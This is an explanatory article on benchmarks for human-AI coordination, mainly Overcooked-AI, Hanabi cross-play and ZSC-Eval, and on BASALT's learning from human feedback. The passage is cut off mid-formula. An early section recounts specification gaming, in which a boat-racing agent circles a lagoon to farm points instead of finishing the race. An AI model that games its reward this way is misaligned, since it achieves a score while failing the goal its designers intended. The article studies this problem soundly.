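# Benchmarks for human-AI cooperation and for learning from human feedback without a reward function

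## Rewards, partners and the two things these benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Many benchmarks test agents, programs that act step by step in a game or another environment, and most of these score the agent with a number that the environment produces, such as points in a video game. For some agents, that number is misleading or missing. An agent meant to work with people may score well with the partners it trained with but badly with a stranger. An agent that should build a house in the style of the surrounding village has no score, because nobody knows how to write a rule that would compute one. The main benchmarks built for these cases are Overcooked-AI, a simplified two-player cooking game, and BASALT, a set of tasks in the building game Minecraft that people judge by watching recordings.

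### Agents, policies and reward functions

An agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen, say), takes an action and receives the next observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. A reward function, written as code or a formula, defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to what happens. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many game-playing agents, adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. The training cannot account for anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward function.

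The boat-racing game CoastRunners is an example of what can follow. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe how the company added the game to an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timed to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

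The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards on the way to an outcome had changed the optimal policy, so going in circles was the best thing to do under those rewards. A more capable algorithm would only have found the lagoon sooner. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieves high reward without behaving as the designer intended. They blame the habit of treating a reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is at most evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants.

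A designer could try to write a better reward function for a boat race, such as one that rewards crossing the finish line, but this approach soon fails for other tasks. One of the BASALT tasks asks the agent to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. To reward this in code, a designer would first need a formula for "scenic".

### Learning from human feedback

The alternative is to let people supply the information that the reward function would have carried. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) call all techniques that do this "learning from human feedback" in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, which set out BASALT. They use "feedback" more broadly than in everyday speech, to mean any information about the designer's intent, whether or not it corrects something the agent has done. Even a hand-written reward function counts as feedback. The term is therefore broader than "reinforcement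 learning from human feedback", the chatbot training method in which people rate a model's responses.

Demonstrations, one of the two main types of human feedback, are recordings of a person doing the task, with both the observations and the actions. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the person's actions. For each recorded moment, the network receives what the person saw and assigns a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. (The usual formulation minimises the average of −log π(a|o), where π(a|o) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action a after the observation o.) This requires no reward, but the policy copies human errors along with human skill. It is also dependable only in situations like those in the recordings. One small mistake can carry the agent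 into a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its predictions are poor and another mistake is more likely.

The other main type of feedback is the comparison, in which a person watches two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. Researchers can use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, and then use its output in place of the missing reward function. People can make these comparisons even if they can't do the task themselves.

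Clark and Amodei had already suggested both routes for the boat. Nearly all people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would try too, and a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the circling. They proposed these as research directions and reported no experiment with either.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

Even when the reward function is sound, as in chess or Go, an agent may face a player unlike those it trained with. The standard way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself and both sides improve together. Self-play has produced agents that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, even though these agents may never have met a human during training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*,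 ask why switching to human opponents does not make these agents fail. They hypothesize that competition protects the agents, and illustrate this with two small game trees. In each tree, the AI moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the game ends with a payoff.

In the competitive tree, the AI tries to maximize the payoff and the human tries to minimize it. If the AI goes right, the human can go left for a payoff of 3 or right for a payoff of 7. The AI plans for the worst case, so it values the right branch at 3. This is higher than its value for the left branch, so it goes right. The human then mistakenly goes right too, and the AI gets 7.

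In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. If the AI goes left, the human can then go right, which gives each player 8, or left, which gives each player 1. The AI assumes that the human will pick the better option, so it values the left branch at 8 and goes left. The human then goes left by mistake, and both players get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The human makes the same kind of mistake in both games, a wrong turn at the last step, but the AI forecasts the result differently. The payoff is u(a, h) when the AI makes move a and the human answers with h. In the competitive game, the AI values a move at the minimum of u(a, h) over all the human's answers, so the actual payoff cannot be lower than the forecast. In the cooperative game, it values a move at the maximum, so the actual payoff cannot be higher. Any difference from the forecast is therefore a gain for the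 AI in the competitive game and a loss in the cooperative one.

So a cooperative agent has to know something about its partner. Suppose that in a variant of the cooperative tree, the right branch gives a reward of 4 (an invented number) whatever the human does. If the human errs with probability p, the left branch gives an average reward of 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p. Once p exceeds 4/7, the AI does better by going right. The policy that gets the most reward with a given partner is called the best response to that partner. In this example, the best response to a human who never errs is the wrong policy for one who errs more than 4/7 of the time.

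There is some contrary evidence. Teams that mixed people with AI agents did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where the agents had trained by self-play or something close to it. Carroll and colleagues conjecture that the advantage in those games may have come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination with the humans. This explains why they wanted a new environment in which coordination would be the hard part.

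### Strangers who make no mistakes

Cooperation can also break down when neither partner errs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because the levers are identical, the strangers can only pick at random, and their expected reward is 0.1. If one lever is instead worth 0.9, two strangers who both aim for the full point match on one of the other nine levers one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

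An agent trained by self-play never chooses the odd lever. It learns to pick one of the nine full-value levers with its own copy and scores a perfect 1.0 in training, but fails when paired with an agent from another training run that learned to pick a different one. Each policy is optimal with a copy of itself, but the two agents lack a shared convention because nothing in the rules favors one full-value lever over another.

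Hu and colleagues gave the name zero-shot coordination to the problem of working well with a new partner without practising together first. Their definition is fairly strict. The designers build their agents separately and cannot agree on a strategy beforehand, although they may agree on a training method, and neither agent sees any record of how the other behaves. Later authors often use the term more loosely. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes humans among the partners. The difference matters when interpreting results, because a human partner has not agreed to any training method.

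The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. A run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, so the same code with a new seed gives a new agent. Let J(A, B) be the average total reward when agent A takes the first player's role and agent B the second's. The self-play score of A is J(A, A). The cross-play score of A and B is the average of J(A, B) and J(B, A), so that each agent plays both roles. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers extend this to many seeds. They put the score of every pairing in a square table, average the diagonal, where each agent is paired with itself, to get the self-play score, and average the other cells to get the cross-play score. A large gap between the two averages means the agents rely on conventions specific to their own training run.

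The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be very large. Hu and colleagues measured it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run read the same hint as "play your second card". The gap also appears in games without hidden information. Kang and colleagues placed four agents in the middle of a small grid, in full view of one another, and rewarded them for reaching four different destinations. The destinations can be assigned in 24 ways, and agents from separate runs tended to settle on incompatible assignments. Agents trained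 with plain self-play earned 990.0 with their own copies and 77.4 in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues recommend cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, because agents that can't work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with humans. By this reasoning, a good cross-play score is necessary for working well with people, but their own data suggest it is not sufficient. They had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two bots. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it averaged 9.15 with the club members. A bot trained by the paper's method, which stops an agent from relying on arbitrary choices among interchangeable options, averaged 15.75.

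Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents produced by the same code are too alike to count as strangers, even when their seeds differ. They varied the details of the code, kept the 11 versions that played competently, and found that cross-play scores were almost the same for agents from the same version (4.89) as for agents from different versions (4.85). This is reassuring, but the study covered only one game and one training method, and every partner was an AI agent. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers have rarely checked directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. The paper sets out a plan to do so with 100 participants.

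### What each benchmark leaves unknown

The main benchmarks differ in which of these two difficulties they keep. In Overcooked-AI, the agent knows the reward but not its partner. Two players earn points for each soup they deliver, and the agent can train on the same function later used to score it. The score measures how well the pair plays together, so it means little unless you know who the partner was.

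In BASALT the agent has no partner and the reward is unknown. The task is described in a paragraph of English, and people compare recordings to decide which agent did better. This takes more work than the way researchers had usually evaluated learning from human feedback, which was to hide an ordinary video game's score during training and use it for the test. Shah and colleagues object in their 2021 proposal that the environment may then reveal the goal. In many Atari games an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity reach high scores without receiving a reward. In Hopper, a standard simulated movement task, an agent trained with the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright for longer goes together with scoring more. A method could therefore do well on such a test while learning very little from people.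 Minecraft allows so many different goals that it is much harder to infer the designer's goal from the environment alone.

A third group of benchmarks keeps both unknowns. It builds on the assistance game, a formal model of a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person knows. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the assistant helps someone build a house in a Minecraft-like world without having seen the plan. It must infer the person's goal from their actions while fitting its own work around theirs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but struggled to help when it did not. Laidlaw and colleagues think it struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time.

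## Overcooked-AI: the game and the first experiment

Carroll and colleagues used game trees to illustrate their prediction that an agent will do badly with a person if it expects its partner to be perfect or to be like itself. They built Overcooked-AI to test this prediction. They also needed an environment where reinforcement learning works well. They based it on Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together, and simplified the game to a few rules.

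### How a round works

The kitchen is a small grid. Players walk on the floor tiles, and the other tiles are counters, pots, serving areas, or dispensers that supply unlimited onions or dishes. Onions, dishes and soups are the only objects. At every timestep each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the player. At a dispenser the player picks something up, and at a pot or an empty counter the player puts down what they are carrying.

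To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot and leave them to cook for 20 timesteps. One of them then puts the soup in a dish and takes it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A round lasts 400 timesteps, and the score is the total number of points earned. Because every soup occupies a pot for at least 20 timesteps, a team with only one pot must score below 400.

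The reinforcement learning agents receive the complete state of the kitchen, so the only thing they have to guess is what the partner will do next. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a person standing near a dish dispenser and a finished soup while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. Because of the kitchen's shape, the person is better placed to bring onions and the agent to deliver, so the best plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. But the person seems to be reaching for a dish. If the agent expects the best plan anyway, it heads for its own dish dispenser, and both players go after the same soup while the other pot stays unfilled.

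The rules have changed since 2019. HumanCompatibleAI's software package, *Overcooked-AI*, allows soups with up to three ingredients. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* uses kitchens with tomatoes as well as onions, where a pot starts cooking automatically when full. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) warns that such differences make some versions vastly easier than others. In the version current in January 2024, a player could start cooking too early and produce a soup worth nothing; earlier versions prevented this. Which version a researcher used is often unclear, so published scores on the same layout may not be comparable.

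### The five layouts

Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five layouts to make either movement or strategy difficult. Researchers still use all five, for example in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

Cramped Room is a small open room that both players share. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a single pot at the top and a serving area at the bottom right. The players easily collide, so they must stay out of each other's way while keeping the pot in use.

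In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate area. One has a short path from the onions to the pots, and the other has a short path from the pots to the serving area. The pair does best if each player does the job that is easier on their side. But they can score without cooperating, because each player can complete the whole cooking process alone, as *ZSC-Eval* (2023) points out.

Coordination Ring has one narrow loop of floor, and players work back and forth between the bottom left and top right corners. If one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they meet and neither can pass. Either direction works as long as both players choose the same one, much like the identical levers in the game that Hu and colleagues used.

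Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that one player can reach only the onions and dishes, while the other can reach only the pots and the serving area. The first player has to pass everything over a counter. Collisions are impossible, but neither player can deliver a soup alone. This dependence also slows training, according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*. The first player earns nothing until the second has learned to use what arrives on the counter, and the second can rarely practise, because an untrained partner acting at random seldom passes an onion.

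Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. The obvious method is to carry each onion all the way round to the pots, but players score more if one passes onions across the counter to the other. A player who waits at the counter for onions gains nothing if the partner does not use this strategy.

### Two human models from one set of recordings

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing the game so that they could train and test agents with models that behave like people. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who played in pairs through a web page. A full recording lasted about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as a test round. The researchers removed recordings that stopped early or had very low scores. They describe the cut-off as roughly what one person could earn alone. It ranged from 150 points on Coordination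 Ring to 280 on Asymmetric Advantages, and was 160 on Forced Coordination, although one person alone can earn nothing there. They kept 12 recordings for Forced Coordination and between 15 and 17 for each of the other layouts, or about 18,000 timesteps per layout. The models trained on these recordings therefore imitate fairly competent pairs rather than everyone who played.

The researchers randomly divided the recordings for each layout into two groups and trained a separate model on each by behaviour cloning. They used one, called the training model here, as a partner during training and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing. If they had used a single model for both, an agent could have earned a high score by learning that model's quirks, and the score would not have measured how well it played with anyone else.

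Neither model had much data to learn from. If the two groups were equal in size, each model for Forced Coordination learned from six games. To help the models generalise, Carroll and colleagues gave them 64 hand-chosen features instead of the full grid. These included the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each stage of filling and cooking. They trained five versions of each model from different seeds, then picked one of each by hand so that the proxy would score slightly higher than the training model. They reasoned that an imitation of a person usually plays a little worse than the person, so the proxy, which stood in for the real human, should be the better player.

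They checked the models by pairing each one with itself. On Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of the models scored about as well as an average human. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much lower, so the simulated human in the tests on those two layouts played considerably worse than the people it was supposed to represent.

Two models could also get stuck walking into each other indefinitely, because the situation never changed and so neither did their choice of action. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a model take a random action once it has spent three or more timesteps in the same position. They report that, as far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on behaviour. The proxy therefore gets out of a deadlock by luck, whereas a person would notice the problem and step aside.

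*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* offers a possible explanation for why the models get stuck. In 58 percent of the recorded timesteps the human action was "do nothing", perhaps because the game ran too fast for people to react. A model that copies such data faithfully will stand still most of the time. It could still match average human scores, as the models did on three layouts, because the people were standing still too. But if the explanation is right, the proxy imitates people's difficulty keeping up with the game as well as their decisions about how to cook.

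### The agents and the gold standard

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained without human play with agents that had learned from it in some way. They trained a separate agent for each layout, so no agent had to play on an unfamiliar one.

The self-play agent trained with copies of itself using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Deliveries are rare early in training, so the researchers also gave small rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot. They gradually reduced these extra rewards to zero, so by the end the agent was learning from deliveries alone.

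Population-based training replaces the single agent with a group of agents, three in this experiment. Every pair in the group trains together, and at intervals a copy of the best agent replaces the worst, with random changes to training settings such as the learning rate. Working with several partners might help an agent cope better with a new one, but all three agents had the same network design and none had seen human play.

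The coupled planner uses search and involves no learning. It finds the joint plan that lets two players deliver soups fastest, carries out only its own first action, observes what the partner actually did and then plans again. This lets it adjust when the partner does something unexpected, but each new plan still assumes that the partner will follow it perfectly.

The simplest way to use human data is to have the training model itself play as the agent, called an imitation agent. The researchers' main proposal is to train a new agent, called here the human-aware agent, by reinforcement learning with the training model as its partner. The training model's policy stays fixed, so its moves are part of the environment and the new agent faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. It learns an approximate best response to the training model. On most layouts, if training began with a competent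 human model, the agent tended to let the model do all the cooking and never learned to play well itself. The researchers therefore began with pure self-play and gradually switched to the human model. They did not need to do this on Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing. They also built a planner that used the training model to predict its partner's moves.

If the self-play agent scores far less with the proxy than with its own copy, it may be failing to coordinate, or the proxy may just be slow, which would lower any agent's score. To interpret the scores, the researchers needed an estimate of what is achievable with the proxy. They got one by training another agent with the proxy itself as its partner, and called its score the "gold standard". This agent would be useless as a product because it trains on the test partner.

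In the notation used earlier for cross-play, let J(A, B) be the average score of agent A with partner B. Let S be the self-play agent, G the gold-standard agent and H the human proxy. The drop in the self-play agent's score then divides into two parts:

J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(S, H)]

The first bracket is the loss from having a weaker partner, which even an agent trained for that partner suffers. The second is the loss from not knowing how the partner plays. Since G comes from an imperfect training process, a true best response might score higher, so the second bracket may underestimate this loss. Similarly, the difference between the human-aware agent's score and the gold standard is what that agent loses because the training model and the proxy behave differently.

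### Results with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues ran 100 rounds for each pairing and repeated the reinforcement learning experiments with five seeds. They show the average scores in bar charts without a table of values, so the results are best read as a ranking.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored extremely well when paired with themselves. With the proxy, they scored much lower and struggled even to match the imitation agent, which only copies people. The human-aware agent did better than the self-play and population-trained agents and came closer to the gold standard, while the imitation agent tended to fall in between. The gold standard was itself lower than the self-play scores, so part of the drop was due to the proxy's weaker play. But the self-play agent also fell well short of the gold standard, and the proxy's skill doesn't explain that gap. Population-based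 training helped little here, although it was tried because it exposes the agent to a variety of partners.

Knowledge of people in general was enough to help the reinforcement learning agent, but the planner benefited only from exact knowledge of its partner. The search took so much computation that the researchers could run it on only two layouts, for 100 timesteps at a time, and they multiplied the scores by four. Paired with a copy of itself, the coupled planner did better than the self-play agent. With the proxy, its score fell far below the gold standard, largely because it planned for a partner that moves without delay, and human play is much slower. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did well, but one that had only the training model often did very badly and earned little or nothing in some rounds. The researchers had made both the planner and the human models deterministic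 to keep the search manageable, and the pair would fall into a loop that lasted until the end of the round.

The training model and the proxy also learned by the same method from recordings of the same kind of player, and both followed the random-action rule. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training model was very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person. This similarity favours the human-aware agent in simulation and was one reason to repeat the comparison with people.

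### The study with 60 people

For the user study, the researchers recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk and paired each with a self-play, population-trained or human-aware agent. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order, and the researchers again measured the team's reward over 400 timesteps.

The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the remaining two. Across all layouts, an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, found a significant effect of agent type (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some cases, a person with the human-aware agent also scored significantly more than two people playing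 together. The human pairs' scores came from the first 400 timesteps of a longer game. A pair that knew the round was about to end might have hurried to deliver a last soup, but Carroll and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suggest this was because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it. People learned within a round to keep out of the way, which the proxy could never do. An agent with rigid habits gains most from a partner who works around them, so the advantage shrank with real people. The two experiments are also not quite comparable, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran the simulations, but did not repeat the study with the improved agents.

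The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, first because the researchers chose which rounds to exclude after collecting the data. They inspected the rounds by hand and removed those in which the person did nothing or the recording was too short. They also removed many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, possibly to see whether they could break it, since they knew their partner was an AI. In total they discarded 41 rounds: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. Excluding people who weren't trying to cook is defensible, because their rounds reveal little about cooperation, but it affects the main comparison. With the uncooperative rounds included, the human-aware agent's advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06), though its advantage over population-based training remained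 significant. The appendix mistakenly gives the overall effect in that analysis as F(2, 250) = 4.10 with p < .01. For three groups, p = (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2), where d is the second number in the brackets, so the p-value for this result is about .018.

Another problem is that the analysis must have counted each round as a separate observation. The 224 in the first result is the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation. With 60 people in three groups, it could be at most 57 if each person counted once. Rounds played by the same person are not independent, because someone who is quick on one layout is probably quick on the next. Treating them as independent usually makes p-values too small.

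Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the paper, raised further doubts about the draft by Carroll and colleagues. One observed that the error bars in a results figure overlapped in all but two layouts, and asked whether the statistical test distinguished between layouts. Another noted that a fixed order of layouts could produce learning effects. Everyone had the same order, so this would not favour one agent over another, but it makes the layouts harder to compare because people had more practice by the last one.

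### Why the human-aware agent did better

Carroll and colleagues tested how well each policy predicted what the people in the study did. The self-play and population-trained policies were poor predictors, while the training model and the proxy were decent ones. This fits the explanation the game trees suggest. A self-play agent acts as if its partner will do what it would do, which is often wrong when the partner is a person.

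The researchers give examples from the recorded rounds, though they present their reading of them as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually played as if everyone would move in one particular direction for each part of the job, and they kept bumping into a person coming the other way until the person gave way. The human-aware agent gave way more readily when carrying onions, but it still kept to the shorter path when taking a dish to collect a soup.

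Results across layouts also varied to some extent with the quality of the human model. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the training model imitated people poorly, the human-aware agent had adapted to a partner that behaved unlike real people, and it did less well. On Asymmetric Advantages, results depended on which side the agent played. On one side, reinforcement learning worked badly and produced an agent that left most of the hard work to the human model. On the other side, where training went well, the person and the agent together scored higher than two people did.

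Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation for the result. The training model chooses its actions with some randomness, so an agent that trains with it encounters many more situations than an agent in self-play does. Perhaps any sufficiently erratic partner would have helped as much, and the human data were unnecessary. The researchers think this is unlikely, because population-based training should also make an agent more robust, and a planner can act sensibly from any situation, yet both did badly with the proxy. The evidence from population-based training is not very strong, since three agents of the same design that train together may well settle on the same habits. The researchers accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They suggest testing this by training one agent on arbitrary layouts, where habits that suit only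 one kitchen would be of little use.

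## Tests with simulated partners

Carroll and colleagues needed 60 people to compare three agents. A researcher who wants to compare seven training methods, and repeat the comparison after every code change, cannot keep recruiting people. Most cooperation scores therefore come from simulated partners, which are programmed or trained agents that take a person's place. There are many of these scores. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked.

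*ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperative agents, reports tests with both human and simulated partners. In the human study, 145 people played 14 rounds each for about 59 yuan per person. That makes 2,030 rounds, or 145 for each agent on each layout. In simulation, each method played at least 5,000 rounds per layout (five training runs, at least 20 partners and 50 rounds with each), which required only computer time. Another team with the same simulated partners can also repeat the test, whereas people improve with practice and can meet an agent for the first time only once.

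### Kinds of simulated partner

The easiest partners to obtain are agents from other training runs, because they require no human data. However, they may be too similar to the partners that the tested agent trained with. The ZSC-Eval team trained several populations of agents with the same method but varied the seeds, settings and network designs, and the populations still learned similar behaviours.

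A scripted partner follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "carry onions and do nothing else". This tests the agent's response to one known habit. Yu and colleagues used scripted partners with deliberate biases alongside their tests with people. But someone has to write every script, which is difficult in complex environments.

Researchers can also train a population of partners that the tested agent doesn't play with until the test. To vary the partners' skill, they include copies saved early in training, which play like beginners. A popular training method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), also relies on saved copies. It trains self-play agents from many seeds, saves each at several stages and then trains a new agent with all of them as partners.

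Human proxies, such as the one Carroll and colleagues built for Overcooked, imitate recorded people. They are the most widely used test partners, according to the ZSC-Eval team, but they require recordings of people in each new environment. Researchers often combine several kinds of partner. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, for example, uses a human proxy and agents trained with five different methods.

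### Reading a cross-play table

The table below gives invented average scores for four self-play agents that differ only in their seeds. The row shows which agent plays first, and the column shows which plays second.

| First player | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 240 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Run 2 | 180 | 220 | 0 | 20 |
| Run 3 | 20 | 40 | 260 | 60 |
| Run 4 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 240 |

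The self-play average, on the diagonal, is 240. The cross-play average is 60, so the agents lose three quarters of their score when the partner comes from another run. Runs 1 and 2 are an exception. They score 200 or 180 together, depending on which plays first, so they have probably learned compatible habits, such as walking round the kitchen in the same direction. Without those two cells, the cross-play average is 34.

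Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Coordination Ring. Self-play agents scored 287 with their own copies and 41 in cross-play, while FCP agents scored 159 and 166, which almost closed the gap. The cross-play score also has to be high, as results for Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) show. MEP resembles FCP but also rewards the training partners for behaving differently from one another. On Forced Coordination, MEP agents scored 38 with their own copies and 43 in cross-play, so they did about equally badly in both.

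### How ZSC-Eval creates and chooses partners

Cross-play leaves out partners with habits that self-play never produces, such as someone who will not deliver soups. ZSC-Eval creates these partners by changing what one player gets rewarded for. Its developers list events in the game and attach a weight to each, and the partner trains on the reward

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

Here s is the state of the kitchen, a is the players' joint action, r is the game's own reward, φ records which events occurred and w contains their weights. The possible weights for putting an ingredient in a pot are −20, 0, 3 and 10, so a partner may avoid the job, be indifferent to it or favor it. At most three events have nonzero weights. The formula includes the game's reward to give the partner some reason to help.

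A second agent trains alongside this partner on the ordinary reward and becomes its approximate best response. The developers discard any partner that cannot deliver a soup with its best response. They generated up to 194 candidates this way and selected up to 30 test partners.

Many of the candidates demand the same thing from a teammate. Suppose (all the numbers in this example are invented) that partner A never delivers soups, partner B never fetches dishes and partner C never touches onions. A and B behave differently, but both need a teammate who serves. ZSC-Eval therefore compares the best responses instead of the partners. It counts how often each event occurs in the play of partner i's best response, writes the average counts as a vector θᵢ and scores a set of partners S by

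BR-Div(S) = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

For two partners, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that their vectors span, so it is close to zero when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the events are onions put in a pot and soups delivered, and the best responses to A, B and C have the counts (0, 6), (1, 6) and (18, 0). Then {A, B} scores 36 × 37 − 36² = 36, while {A, C} scores 36 × 324 − 0² = 11,664. ZSC-Eval samples many sets, favoring those with larger determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. It then adds an earlier copy of each chosen partner, saved when the partner and its best response earned about half as much together.

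The remaining step is to score an agent π with these partners. Average points would be misleading, because 60 points is a good result with a beginner and a poor one with an expert. ZSC-Eval divides the agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner:

BR-Prox(π, i) = J(π, πᵢ) / J(BR(πᵢ), πᵢ)

This is the gold standard of Carroll and colleagues turned into a ratio and applied to every partner. Continuing the example, suppose the test uses A, C and their beginner versions:

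| Partner | Best response's score | Tested agent's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 108 | 0.90 |
| C | 120 | 30 | 0.25 |
| A as a beginner | 80 | 64 | 0.80 |
| C as a beginner | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |

ZSC-Eval reports the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the ratios. Here that is the average of 0.60 and 0.80, or 0.70. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters makes the result less sensitive to outliers but hides the agent's failure with C. The developers also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but this still does not show how bad the worst quarter is, and that quarter may matter most for a product that has to work with everybody.

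### Which training methods held up

ZSC-Eval compared self-play with six methods designed for new partners, using nine Overcooked layouts and three population sizes. Self-play came last in 81 percent of the comparisons. Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP) came first in 48 percent and MEP in 30 percent. In a football task with three teammates, self-play scored 0.20 on the proximity measure, while the other methods scored 0.66 to 0.81.

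HSP's lead is harder to trust than MEP's results because HSP, unlike MEP, trains its agent with partners similar to those in the test. HSP's training partners have event-based rewards, and ZSC-Eval makes its test partners in much the same way, though it restricts the rewards more and selects the partners differently. ZSC-Eval criticises other tests for using partners that resemble the training partners, and the same objection applies to its own test of HSP.

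Relative to the best response, all the methods did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones, and larger training populations helped less with experts. The developers suspect that the methods produce too few different experts to train with. They also found little difference between the methods in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, because even self-play did well there. The differences were clearer in kitchens that required more sharing or offered several recipes.

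On Forced Coordination, however, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents dropped from 200 points with their own copies to 10 in cross-play with agents from other runs. The two teams used different code as well as different partners, so the partners alone may not explain the difference between their results. Still, the difference is a reason to name the partners when calling a layout easy.

### Hanabi and a shared set of human proxies

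Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own, whereas both players in Overcooked see the whole kitchen. A Hanabi team builds five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, for a total of 50 cards. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card or playing a 5 recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but a team that loses all its lives gets zero. Because hints are scarce, experienced players use conventions that give a hint more meaning than its literal content.

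Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained four human proxies for this game, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They started with behaviour cloning on 147,621 games from the website hanab.live, whose players followed a documented family of conventions. The clones were fragile. In three-player games with their own copies, they scored zero about 71 percent of the time. The researchers therefore continued training by self-play, but with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The training minimises

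(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(clone ‖ proxy)

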